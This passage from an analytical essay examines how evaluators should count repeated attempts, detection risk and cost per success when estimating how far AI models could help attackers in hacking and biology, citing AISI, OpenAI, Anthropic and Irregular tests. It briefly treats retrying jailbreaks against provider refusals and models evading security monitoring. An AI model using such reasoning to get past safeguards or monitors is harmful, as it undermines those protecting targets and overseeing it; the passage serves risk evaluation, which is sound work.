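where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a fixed number for a given b. Schaeffer and colleagues proved the converse as well, under mild conditions: a benchmark that follows a power law with exponent b must have this pile of hard tasks near zero. In the mixed benchmark b is 0.5, so ten times as many attempts leave about a third as many tasks unsolved.

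The same explanation also covers an exception. When Hughes and colleagues attacked Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, the average success rate rose with the number of attempts faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the attacks got through on every request within the attempts allowed, so the data contained no group of very hard requests to slow the rise.

For a tester, the slow curve is easy to misread. Wei and colleagues ran a model on three collections of capture-the-flag puzzles, raised k from 1 to 10, and saw the gains shrink as k grew. Part of that flattening comes simply from the easy puzzles dropping out. On an unsolved puzzle with a 2% success rate, the fiftieth attempt is exactly as likely to work as the first. An attacker with one particular target faces a single p and the exponential curve that goes with it, while an attacker who will settle for any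 of a hundred targets faces something closer to the benchmark's curve. (An attacker who has failed 49 times does have reason to suspect that p is lower than they had hoped.)

The exponent may also change from one model to the next. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, analysed a single linear layer trained on examples, some inherently noisier than others. More training data made the benchmark's curve steeper, until the exponent reached a ceiling set by the number of inherently hard examples. Simulations matched the theory, and two small tests on real data, one with image labels and one with school mathematics, gave similar results. Language models are far more complicated, but if the result carries over to them, a tester can't reuse an old model's curve for a new model, and an attacker who trains a model further gets more out of each retry.

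### Predicting a thousand attempts from a few

Measuring pass@1,000 directly is rarely affordable. AISI paid roughly $10 for a hacking run with a 50-million-token cap. At that price, a thousand attempts at each of its 71 capture-the-flag tasks would cost about $710,000. Evaluators can instead run a few attempts and extrapolate.

The most common way to predict pass@k for more attempts than were run is to plot it against k for the available attempts, with both axes logarithmic, and extend a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, list several faults in this method. The points on the line all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. The line also has no upper limit, and in their tests it often predicted success rates above 100%.

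Even a real power law may become apparent only after many attempts. For example, if a benchmark's unsolved share after k attempts were 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.2, the 0.9/k term would dominate at first. A power law fitted to the results for 1 and 10 attempts would predict that 0.4% of the tasks remain unsolved after 1,000. The true figure would be 2.6%, because by then nearly all the remaining failures come from the second term, which shrinks more slowly.

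Kazdan and colleagues model the tasks' success rates instead of the curve. Their method has three steps:

1. Give each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, and among equals to the one with the fewest attempts.
2. Assume that the tasks' success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Choose the α and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely.
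3. Average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution, for whatever k is of interest.

The first step directs attempts to the hard tasks. A model will almost certainly solve a task within 1,000 attempts whether its success rate is 25% or 75%, so further attempts at that task are wasted. But a success rate of 0.1% gives a 63% chance of solving the task within 1,000 attempts, while a rate of 0.01% gives less than 10%, and telling these two rates apart takes many attempts. Success rates in the mixed benchmark in the table above follow a beta distribution with α = 0.5 and β = 4.5, and step three gives the 93% at 1,000 attempts. For a beta distribution, the power-law exponent b equals α.

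The researchers tested the method on existing records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 tasks, drawn from programming contests, school mathematics competitions and harmful requests. In the main comparison, each method used 10,000 attempts in total, roughly 80 per task, and the researchers checked its predictions against the full records. The new method came closest across the models and datasets. An earlier method by Schaeffer and colleagues, which also fits a distribution but first sorts the tasks into bins by estimated success rate, did better than the straight line but consistently predicted too little success at large k, so a tester who relied on it would underestimate a persistent attacker.

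The gap was wider on artificial data. In a test with 64 tasks and an average of four attempts per task, the new method's predictions for 1,000 attempts were typically off by about a quarter of a percentage point, compared with about 17 points for the binned method. The test favored the new method because the researchers had spread the success rates evenly between 0 and 1, and an even spread is a beta distribution.

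Real benchmarks may not fit a beta distribution, in which case adding attempts won't correct the prediction. Impossible tasks are a particular problem. Kazdan and colleagues describe a benchmark on which half the tasks have a 30% success rate and the other half can't be solved, so pass@k never exceeds 50%. If a tester spreads attempts evenly over those tasks, the method can't distinguish the impossible ones from the hard ones and overestimates success. Sending more attempts to the hard tasks reduces this error.

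The method also assumes that p stays fixed from one attempt to the next. That assumption fails if an attacker studies each failure and changes the approach, or if a model gets feedback on its errors. The researchers could not check success rates below one in 10,000, and they note that AI developers need predictions for numbers of attempts several orders of magnitude larger than theirs. Their tasks were also short compared with a hacking run, where even 80 attempts per task would strain a tester's budget.

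### OpenAI's 367 attempts

OpenAI made an extrapolation of this kind before it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), its researchers trained the model further on hacking puzzles and then asked whether retries alone could lift it to a worrying level. They fitted the scores on professional-level puzzles to

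pass@k = 100 · (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to reach 75%. Here p is the success rate of one attempt, and α allows for retries that resemble one another (it is a different quantity from the α of the beta distribution). If α were 0.5, for instance, 367 attempts would be worth only about 19 independent ones.

The researchers call this a naive estimate, and it is probably too low for an attacker who simply repeats the same attempt. The formula uses a single p for all the puzzles and attributes diminishing returns to similarity between retries, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues attribute them to differences in difficulty between puzzles. It also assumes that every puzzle can be solved with enough attempts. Fitted to the mixed benchmark's results for 1 and 10 attempts, OpenAI's formula predicts 75% after 30 attempts and 95% after 83, but reaching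 those levels actually takes 64 and about 1,700 attempts. If gpt-oss could not solve some of the professional puzzles at all, it might never reach 75%. But an attacker who learned from each failure could need fewer than 367 attempts.

At $10 an attempt, 367 attempts would cost $3,670. That is too much for the amateur on RAND's scale, but well within the budget of the professional working alone. Wallace and colleagues thought this many attempts might be feasible for well-resourced attackers who can work on their own copy of the target, but would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

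### The k in published tests

Most published tests credit the model with far fewer attempts. Wei and colleagues reviewed seven earlier tests and found that two did not use repeated attempts. The table gives the value of k for the other five, followed by the gpt-oss estimate and tests from 2026. The last column gives the success rate per attempt at which k attempts at a single task have an even chance of producing a success.

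| Test | Attempts credited (k) | Success rate per attempt that gives even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, original paper (2024) | 3 | 21% |
| NYU CTF, puzzles from a student competition (2024) | 5 | 13% |
| UK and US government institutes' test of OpenAI's o1 (2024) | 10 | 6.7% |
| OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini (2025) | 12, estimated from 16 | 5.6% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 30 | 2.3% |
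| OpenAI's estimate for gpt-oss to reach 75% (2025) | 367 | 0.19% |
| Claude Mythos Preview on Cybench (April 2026) | 1, measured over 10 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra on SRE-Bench (September 2026) | 1 and 4 | 50% and 16% |
| GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench (September 2026) | 5 | 13% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy (December 2026) | 1, measured over 12 | 50% |

At $10 a run, k values from 3 to 30 cost $30 to $300 per task. By money alone, these tests all represent an attacker near the bottom of RAND's lowest level.

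A tester chooses separately how many attempts to make and how many to allow for in the reported score. Anthropic reported pass@30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the later Claude Opus 4.5, it again made 30 attempts at each Cybench puzzle but reported a pass@1 of 89%. Thirty attempts give a precise estimate of how often an attacker with one try would succeed, but only a rough estimate for an attacker with thirty. Comparing the two models' scores directly would understate the progress between them, because pass@30 is the more lenient measure.

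Pass@1 is enough for the older puzzles because models now solve them nearly every time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model solved every one of the 35 Cybench puzzles in Anthropic's test set on all ten attempts. OpenAI has retired its own capture-the-flag tests for the same reason. Retries still matter on harder tests. In SRE-Bench, a model must work out what a program does without seeing its source code. With four attempts at each of 262 program files, Astra solved 99.2% of them, against 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The token count OpenAI reports with this result includes all four attempts.

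ExploitBench, by contrast, divides progress towards a working exploit into 16 steps. If none of the five attempts produces a working exploit, the model receives credit for every step that any of them reached. If one attempt reached steps one to six and another reached steps one to four and step nine, the model would score seven out of 16, although no single attempt reached more than six steps. An attacker would have to combine the two attempts to benefit. The rule made no difference for Astra, which scored 100%.

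When a model succeeds on every attempt, the number of attempts limits only how sure the tester can be of its success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on Zero Energy in all twelve attempts. A model with a true success rate of 78% would do that about 5% of the time, so 78% is a reasonable lower bound. Even at that rate, two attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, though AISI had switched off the model's safeguards and a setup error had given it a head start. Against a target like that, an attacker hardly needs the retries that a large k allows.

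## When an attacker can really try again

Pass@k describes a real attacker only if the target returns to its starting state after each failure, the attacker can recognise a success, and a failure doesn't prevent further attempts. Organisers build capture-the-flag puzzles to meet all three conditions, but a company's live network or a laboratory experiment usually fails at least one.

### Targets that reset

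Someone who has a copy of a program can run it on their own computer, crash it and restart it as often as they like. But a company's login page may lock an account after a few wrong passwords. Wei and colleagues call the login page a stateful target, because past attempts change how it behaves and the attacker can't undo the change. The copied program is non-stateful, or resettable, so the attacker can restore it or work on several identical copies at once.

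For stateful targets, Wei and colleagues set k, the number of attempts, to 1. A live system also restricts the model within that attempt. If a clumsy query makes a website block the attacker's address, the block lasts for the rest of the run.

They then measured how much a small budget could help an attacker in each case, using an open model that solved 58% of a set of high-school hacking puzzles on a single try. Eight hours on one H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, cost less than $36. Spending that on a resettable target could raise the success rate to above 80%, a relative increase of more than 40%. An attacker with a single try has to spend the money beforehand, on training the model or improving its scaffold, and those methods usually need more computing to improve results.

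The largest gain came from having the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure, based on what went wrong. This took one extra model call per attempt and did better than the plain repetition that pass@k assumes.

For live targets, k = 1 can be too strict. An attacker can study the target from outside, build a replica, and practise on it before making the one real attempt with a better-prepared model. The practice helps more when the replica closely matches the target, and a state agency can build a closer match than an amateur can.

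The attacker may also have more than one target. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of breaking into any one company on a single try. A criminal gang that would take a ransom from anybody could try 50 companies and, if the outcomes are independent, have a 78% chance of getting into at least one. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, list the ability to attack many victims at once among the reasons criminals would adopt an AI tool. Setting k to 1 fits an attacker targeting one particular power station much better than it fits the gang.

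### Knowing that an attempt has worked

Retrying is of little use to an attacker who can't tell which attempt succeeded. Hackers can usually tell. Wei and colleagues point out that breaking into a database reveals hidden data and breaking a cipher produces readable text.

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much a checker helps on their five public benchmarks. In half of the attempts, the model learned after each answer whether it was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), while in the other half it learned only that its answer had been saved. The table shows how much the success rate rose between the first answer and the last.

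| Benchmark | Gain when told the result (points) | Gain when told nothing (points) | Significant effect of feedback on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.2 | 9.3 | Yes |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16.0 | 12.7 | Yes |
| HealthBench | 15.7 | 12.7 | No |
| TerminalBench | 12.4 | 8.4 | No |
| FrontierMath | 7.5 | 5.3 | No |

Feedback probably matters most on Humanity's Last Exam because the models answer its questions without tools and can't test an answer themselves. On the software and mathematics benchmarks, they can check their work by running code. This doesn't explain why feedback matters less on HealthBench, where the models also have no tools, but a points total may be harder to act on than a plain "wrong".

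The feedback helped by keeping the models searching. Without it, 98% of attempts at Humanity's Last Exam ended because the model had settled on an answer and kept repeating it, whether or not it was right. With it, about half ended in a correct answer. Among the attempts that succeeded, those with feedback took slightly more answers. The researchers removed the multiple-choice questions from this benchmark because a model that is told often enough that its answer is wrong can find the right one by elimination.

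The 9.3-point gain overstates what an attacker who cannot check answers would get. The researchers counted an attempt as a success if any of its answers was right, although neither the model nor its user would have known which one. When they counted only the first answer, or only the last, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The rate fell most on HealthBench, because models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. It did not change on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a right answer kept it.

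An attacker who has no way to check answers might use another model to choose among them. In a small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues, a language model that picked the best of several answers recovered much of the performance lost without a checker on some benchmarks. Wallace and colleagues had less success on hacking puzzles. They had gpt-oss propose several next actions at each step and choose the best, and the score rose by no more than four percentage points.

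AISI ran its hacking tasks only with feedback, so we can't tell from the study how much the checker contributed to those scores. This is fair for capture-the-flag tasks, since a real attacker would also see the flag. McFadyen and colleagues consider feedback realistic where an outside check already exists, such as running code or verifying a formal proof, and less realistic for open-ended expert questions.

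Errors in a checker add up over many attempts. If it accepts a share f of wrong answers, the chance that it accepts at least one of N wrong answers is

1 − (1 − f)^N

The model that graded Humanity's Last Exam accepted one of 2,186 wrong answers, using the judgments of two stronger models as the reference. At that rate, false successes would add at most 0.5 percentage points over ten attempts and 4.9 over a hundred. Grading on HealthBench was much noisier, overrating about 17% of answers by a wide margin and underrating about 18%. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out on average, but pass@k keeps the highest-scoring of several answers, which tends to select overrated ones. Some of the gain from repeated attempts on HealthBench may therefore be grading noise.

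If an attacker can't reliably check a model's answers, extra attempts can be nearly worthless. Suppose 2% of the answers are right, and the attacker's check accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, about two right ones and five wrong ones pass, so an answer that passes has a 29% chance of being right, however many answers the attacker generates.

### Failures that alert the defender

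Wallace and colleagues thought that the 367 attempts they estimated for gpt-oss would deter anyone who has to stay undetected on a live system, and a simple calculation supports this. If defenders had a 1% chance of noticing each failed attempt, an attacker would have a 2.5% chance of making 367 without being noticed.

Detection can be turned into an equivalent number of attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and after each failure the defender notices with probability d and shuts the attacker out for good. An attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

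p ÷ (p + d(1 − p))

With p at 10% and d at 20%, the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is 36%, about the same as with four attempts and no risk of detection. When p is small, the risk of detection limits the attacker to the equivalent of roughly 1/d attempts. A tester who believes a network's owners would catch one failure in five should therefore assume the attacker has about five attempts, however much money the attacker has.

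Testers rarely have a measured value for d, because most simulated networks have no defenders. Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching Zero Energy when GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it. A model that succeeds every time needs only one attempt, but that attempt lasts for hours, and a defender could stop it partway through. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) describes a test that would provide a value for d. (An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a well-resourced hacking group that stays inside a network for a long time.) One model attacks in the styles of five such groups while another, started half an hour earlier, watches the logs, blocks addresses and locks accounts. The researchers record the time from the attacker's first visible action to its first detection.

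A few researchers have compared attacks on the same network with and without defenders. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 an hour to attack each of two simulated networks. With no defender, it captured all six flags on a network of six machines and 20 of 30 flags on a network of thirty. An AI agent guarding a single machine made little difference on the larger network, where the attacker still captured 18 to 21 flags. When the defending agent controlled every machine, the attacker captured no flags on either network, and the defense cost less than $3 in model usage each time.

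The zeros overstate what a real defender could do. On the larger network, the defending agents set firewall rules that made every server unreachable, which a company with customers could not do. The rules also kept the attacker out from the start, so the result is little evidence of how many failed attempts a defender would tolerate before reacting.

The same researchers ran a longer test on a professional training network, where detection failed to stop the attacker. A smaller defending model noticed the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did, but it didn't change the stolen passwords and it locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, the same as with no defence. In the formula above, d is the chance that the defender both notices the attacker and acts effectively. Several of the researchers work for the company that sells the smaller model, so they had no obvious reason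 to exaggerate this failure.

Models have also improved faster at breaking in than at hiding. In Irregular's tests of single skills, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evading security monitoring, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. If this pattern continues, newer models will need fewer attempts to break into a live target but won't be able to make many more before defenders notice. Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that attackers are more likely to adopt a tool if it evades defences at least as well as their existing methods, which would make a model that breaks in well but is easily noticed less attractive to them.

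A company that hosts a model can make it harder for an attacker to keep trying. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its tests of hacking-related jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each try had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, at least one of ten tries would get through 59% of the time. But OpenAI applies stricter refusals and broader monitoring to accounts it judges to be higher risk, so a string of suspicious requests can make the next one less likely to work. A provider can also ban the account, which stops the attempts until the attacker opens another, or limit requests per hour, which only spreads the same attempts over a longer time. Neither measure applies to a model the attacker has downloaded.

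### Why biology allows fewer attempts

In biology and chemistry, an attacker often has no way to check which answers are right. A novice who asks a model the same laboratory question ten times may get several plausible but contradictory answers, and choosing between them takes knowledge the novice lacks. If the model is right 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten answers is right (pass@10) is 97%, but a novice who picks one of the ten at random has only a 30% chance of picking a right answer.

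Even specialists often miss the mistake in a laboratory protocol. On one test of this skill that Wallace and colleagues used, an expert at the 80th percentile answered 54% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's gpt-oss scored lower, even after training on protocols into which another model had inserted errors.

One way to use many answers without a checker is to take a vote. Wallace and colleagues had k copies of gpt-oss answer each multiple-choice question independently and submitted the most popular choice. On their tests of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, increasing k didn't raise the score.

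Voting helps only on questions where the right answer is already the model's most common one. If a model picks the right option 30% of the time and one particular wrong option 50% of the time, adding more votes makes the wrong option more likely to win. If it picks the right option 60% of the time, adding more votes moves its accuracy on that question towards 100%. A benchmark with a mixture of both kinds of question may show no overall change, which would explain the flat result for gpt-oss, though the researchers don't offer an explanation.

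An attacker can test an AI's advice in the laboratory, but only slowly. A failed hacking attempt may produce an error message within seconds, while a failed experiment can take weeks to detect and use up materials that are hard to replace. If each failure takes four weeks, RAND's OC2 professional, who has several weeks, would get one or two attempts, and an OC3 group working for several months might get half a dozen. A larger organisation could run several experiments at once. A novice may also not know why an experiment failed, because they can't easily tell bad advice from a badly performed step.

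An attacker's skill affects the value of retrying more in biology than in hacking. A trained biologist can rule out many wrong answers without lab work, and so gets some of the benefit of asking a model repeatedly. A tester who reports pass@10 on a biology test in effect assumes the attacker has this skill.

### Choosing the score

The choice of score matters a great deal when a model succeeds in only some of its attempts. It doesn't matter when a model always succeeds, as both Astra models did on Zero Energy, or always fails, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in AISI's test of the same network. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial control system, in three of ten. If those were the model's true success rates, three attackers could face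 very different odds.

| What the attacker needs | Score | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only attempt to work | pass@1 | 60% | 30% |
| At least one of three attempts to work | pass@3 | 94% | 66% |
| All three attempts to work | success in every attempt | 22% | 3% |

Pass@1 fits someone who wants to get into one defended network and expects a failed attempt to raise the alarm. Pass@3 fits a gang that would be satisfied with breaching any one of three similar companies, or a group that can rehearse on an exact copy. Requiring success in every attempt fits an attacker who must bring down three sites on the same night.

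By this standard, some published tests give the attacker too few attempts. ExploitBench allows five attempts at each flaw, but an attacker can install the target, a JavaScript engine, on their own machine, see at once whether their code has run, and fail without anyone noticing. The number of attempts at that target should therefore depend on the attacker's money and time.

For written biological or chemical advice, pass@1 (the success rate on a single attempt) suits a single question, but a plan with many steps needs a measure closer to the chance that every attempt succeeds. If a novice can't check any of ten steps, and the model gets each one right 90% of the time independently of the others, the whole plan is right about 35% of the time.

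## From tokens and attempts to the price of a success

For an attacker who can retry freely and can see when an attempt has worked, the main remaining obstacle is cost. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring this as cost per success: the cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number that succeed. Even if a model solves a task in only one attempt out of a hundred, an attacker paying $1 per attempt can expect to spend about $100 for a success, which many criminals could afford.

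### How the token cap changes the price

A higher cap makes the average attempt more expensive and also more likely to succeed, so it can move the cost per success either way. Let c be the price per token, averaged over everything the model reads and writes, and let b be the cap. An attempt that succeeds stops at that point, while one that doesn't usually runs on until it reaches b. As before, y(b) is the share of attempts that succeed within b tokens. Someone who makes independent attempts until one works needs 1/y(b) of them on average, so

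cost per success at cap b = c × (average tokens used per attempt) ÷ y(b)

A tester can work this out for many caps from one set of long runs, just as with the capability curve.

AISI and Irregular did so for some of their difficult hacking tasks, and in both cases the cost per success fell at first and then rose. According to AISI, hardly any attempt succeeds under a very small cap, so the attacker pays for many runs that stop before the model could have finished. Raising the cap lets some of them finish. Beyond a certain point, in most of the runs still going, the model has made a fatal mistake, followed a dead end or met a problem it can't solve, and extra tokens only prolong those runs.

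An attacker can also use the turning point to decide when to abandon a run. Suppose tokens cost $0.20 per million and a success currently costs $40 on average. Continuing an unfinished run for another million tokens costs $0.20, which is worth paying only if the chance of success in that stretch is above 0.2/40, or 0.5%. If the chance is lower, it is better to start a new run.

### The cheapest cap can hide a harder task

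Suppose a model attempts two tasks, with tokens again costing $0.20 per million, about the rate for AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens. On task A, the model has a 0.2 probability of succeeding after 5 million tokens, and otherwise never succeeds. On task B, it has a 0.15 probability of succeeding, and only after 30 million tokens.

| Cap (tokens) | A: average attempt | A: cost per success | B: average attempt | B: cost per success |
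|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $1.00 | $5 | $1.00 | No success possible |
| 30 million | $5.00 | $25 | $6.00 | $40 |
| 50 million | $8.20 | $41 | $9.40 | about $63 |

With a cap of 30 million tokens per attempt, a fifth of the attempts at task A succeed after 5 million tokens and the rest run to the cap. The average attempt uses 25 million tokens, which cost $5, so the expected cost per success is $25. The cap that minimizes the cost per success on A makes task B look impossible.

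Combining the tasks doesn't help. If a tester makes equal numbers of attempts at both, the overall cost per success is $10 at the 5-million cap, $31 at 30 million and $50 at 50 million. To estimate capability without overspending, AISI suggests finding the cap with the lowest cost per success. This works for a single task, but for a mixed set it tends to pick a cap suited to the short tasks. A tester who followed it here would report B as unsolved, even though an attacker could solve it for $40. AISI's own suite contains tasks like B that models solved only when the cap rose above 10 million tokens.

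AISI's illustration of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million has the same problem. At $0.20 per million tokens, a success costs about $8 under the smaller cap and, if the success rate rises with the logarithm of the budget, about $26 under the larger one. An attacker who will take any victim would choose short runs, as would a tester looking for the lowest price, but an attacker who needs one particular difficult target has to pay for long runs. To cover both attackers, a tester can run every attempt to a high cap and afterwards find the cap with the lowest cost per success for each task.

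### What attempts and successes have cost

AISI's runs under its 50-million-token cap cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 turns cost from under $1 on easier challenges to $20 on medium and most hard ones, and a few of the hardest approached $100. These are prices per attempt, but Irregular has also published the price per success for one leading model on two challenges.

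| Challenge | Turn limit | Success rate | Average run | Average successful run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a misused encryption scheme | 100 | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving between machines and exploiting a published flaw | 1,000 | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

On the second challenge, failed runs account for nearly all of the cost. If every successful run had cost exactly $7.15, stopping all runs at that amount would have cut the cost per success from $965 to about $172. Some successful runs presumably cost more, so the real saving would be smaller. But the gap suggests that the $965 reflects Irregular's turn limit as much as the difficulty of the task.

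The 4.16% success rate may also come from a small sample, such as one success in 24 runs. If it does come from those numbers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 21%, which would put the cost per success between about $190 and $38,000.

Cost per success is an average, so an attacker who spends exactly that amount may still fail. When each attempt is cheap and unlikely to work, the chance of at least one success with a total budget B is approximately

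1 − e^(−B/C)

where C is the cost per success. Spending C gives a 63% chance, and spending three times C gives 95%. RAND's amateur, with $1,000, would have about a 99% chance on the encryption challenge and a 65% chance on the other. Both would look like near-failures in a table of success rates.

If the model never solved a task, its cost per success can't be calculated, but the money spent still gives a lower limit. When n attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one success at least 95% of the time. The cost per success is therefore probably more than a third of the total spent. Irregular asks testers to report this total, since a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one that the tester gave up on after $2. A success probably costs more than about $3,300 in the first case, but the limit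 in the second is only about 67 cents. Neither limit applies to an attacker who uses a higher cap or better tools than the tester did.

### Zero Energy for $168

When a model succeeds every time, the cost per success is the average cost of a run. AISI reported such a case in December 2026 with Zero Energy, its simulation of the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike in AISI's earlier simulations, including The Last Ones, the designers planted no weak route for the model to find. AISI built Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

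Constantin gives the cost and duration of the successful runs.

| Model | Successful runs | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No success | No success |

The $50 run that made the headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest, so the median of $168 is a better guide to what an attacker should expect to pay. Strictly, cost per success is calculated from the mean, which would be higher if a few runs were very long.

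On RAND's scale, even the amateur could afford five runs at $168. But the test left out several things that a real attacker would have to pay for or overcome:

- OpenAI's safeguards. An attacker would have to get past them, obtain approved access or steal the model.
- Much of the cost of getting in. Because of the set-up error, according to Thesis9, the models in effect began as if an attacker already had a foothold, though they had no passwords.
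- A security team. The network's only defences were automated.

If a security team stopped nine out of ten runs, the price of a success would rise to at most about $1,680, assuming a stopped run costs no more than a complete one. That is still little money for a professional criminal. The attacker would also lose a target or a way in with each stopped run, and might run out of those before money.

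Some features of the test could have made the price too high. The models had no internet access, and AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that the models might do better with better prompts or tools. The effect of the network's size is unclear, because the network is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users, which leaves the model less to search but also fewer ways in. For the next version, AISI plans to run separate tests from outside the network and from an existing foothold, to distinguish breaking in from moving around once inside.

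### What a flaw in real software has cost

Researchers have also published costs for finding unknown flaws in real programs, where nobody can be sure in advance that there is anything to find. In October 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested AI agents on simulated copies of 2,849 recently deployed smart contracts with no known flaws. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money without human involvement. One pass through all the contracts with OpenAI's GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, and found two that an attacker could have robbed, so each success cost $1,738.

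At a success rate of two in 2,849, or about 0.07%, a tester who sampled a few dozen contracts would almost certainly have found nothing and might have concluded that the model couldn't find exploits. But the two exploits would have yielded $1,847 on average, a profit of $109 each. An attacker who wants money needs a success to cost less than it brings in, so an attack they can afford may still not be worth making. Here the margin was thin and depended on timing. The more valuable of the two flaws was worth about $2,500 when the researchers tested it, but could have yielded nearly $19,000 a few months earlier, when the contract's token was easier to sell in quantity.

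The researchers regard their cost as a rough upper bound because most of the money went to contracts the agent failed to exploit, many of which probably had no profitable flaw. An attacker could use contracts' code patterns and history to choose better candidates before running the model.

The price of a success depends heavily on which runs are counted, as Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos Preview shows. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report about 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The most serious discovery was a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines over a network. The run that found it cost less than $50, but all the runs together cost just under $20,000. They write that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known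 beforehand which run would succeed.

If only that flaw counts as a success, it cost 400 times as much as the run that found it. But the same runs produced several dozen other findings. If several dozen means about forty, the average cost per finding was around $500. The first figure applies to an attacker who needs a way to crash OpenBSD machines, and the second to one who will use any finding.

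A finding may also fall well short of an attack. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, cost roughly $10,000 and uncovered several important flaws. Carlini and colleagues think the one they describe in most detail, a 16-year-old flaw, would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The amounts cover the model's runs. Anthropic also hired professionals to check serious reports by hand before sending them to the software's maintainers, a step an attacker might skip.

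Prices like these make it hard to compare models by the number of flaws they find. Companies reported many more flaws after they received Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software. Epoch AI points out that the programme involves up to $100 million in model credits, so some of the increase may reflect spending, and earlier models might have found the same flaws. The full $100 million would pay for 5,000 searches on the scale of the OpenBSD one.

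### Whose price it is

Most of these figures use list prices, the prices an ordinary customer pays the model's developer. Attackers can use cheaper models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares advertised prices for a 100-million-token run on one of its simulated networks. The run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. With two models whose weights anyone can download, it cost $46 (GLM-5.2) and $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro).

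At those prices, an attacker could make 71 runs with DeepSeek for the cost of one with Opus. Whether the lower price helps the attacker depends on the task. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek got less far than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a cheap run there may fail. On narrower hacking tasks that DeepSeek and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. On the tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

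An attacker who runs a downloaded model on their own hardware pays only the cost of computing, not list prices. AISI didn't use the developers' services for the open models, and it warns that real costs may differ from its estimates. For someone who already has the machines, such as a state agency or an employee with access to a company's servers, an extra run costs little more than electricity. The number of runs they can make then depends mostly on how many hours the machines are free.

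Someone who steals a paying customer's account spends even less, because the customer gets the bill. The number of tokens they can use depends on how soon the customer or the provider notices. We can learn very little about this attacker from a dollar figure. A token count is more useful, because a run of 50 million tokens takes time and leaves a record no matter who pays.

Skill also affects the price. Irregular notes that a sophisticated attacker may invest in better tools and then pay less per attempt than a tester does, while a novice who can't reproduce the tester's set-up pays more. Attackers may also pay for more than tokens. *Beyond Success Rate* argues that tests of security agents should report cost because every tool call and data request also uses up budget. Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model build on another model's progress against the same target, which saved time and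 money. If a company only partly cleans up after a break-in, the next one could therefore cost less than tests indicate.

### What falling prices do to a fixed budget

A dollar figure also goes out of date quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, September 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or 47% a quarter. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents per question.

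If the cost per success C exceeds an attacker's budget B, and prices fall by a factor of r each year, the attacker has to wait

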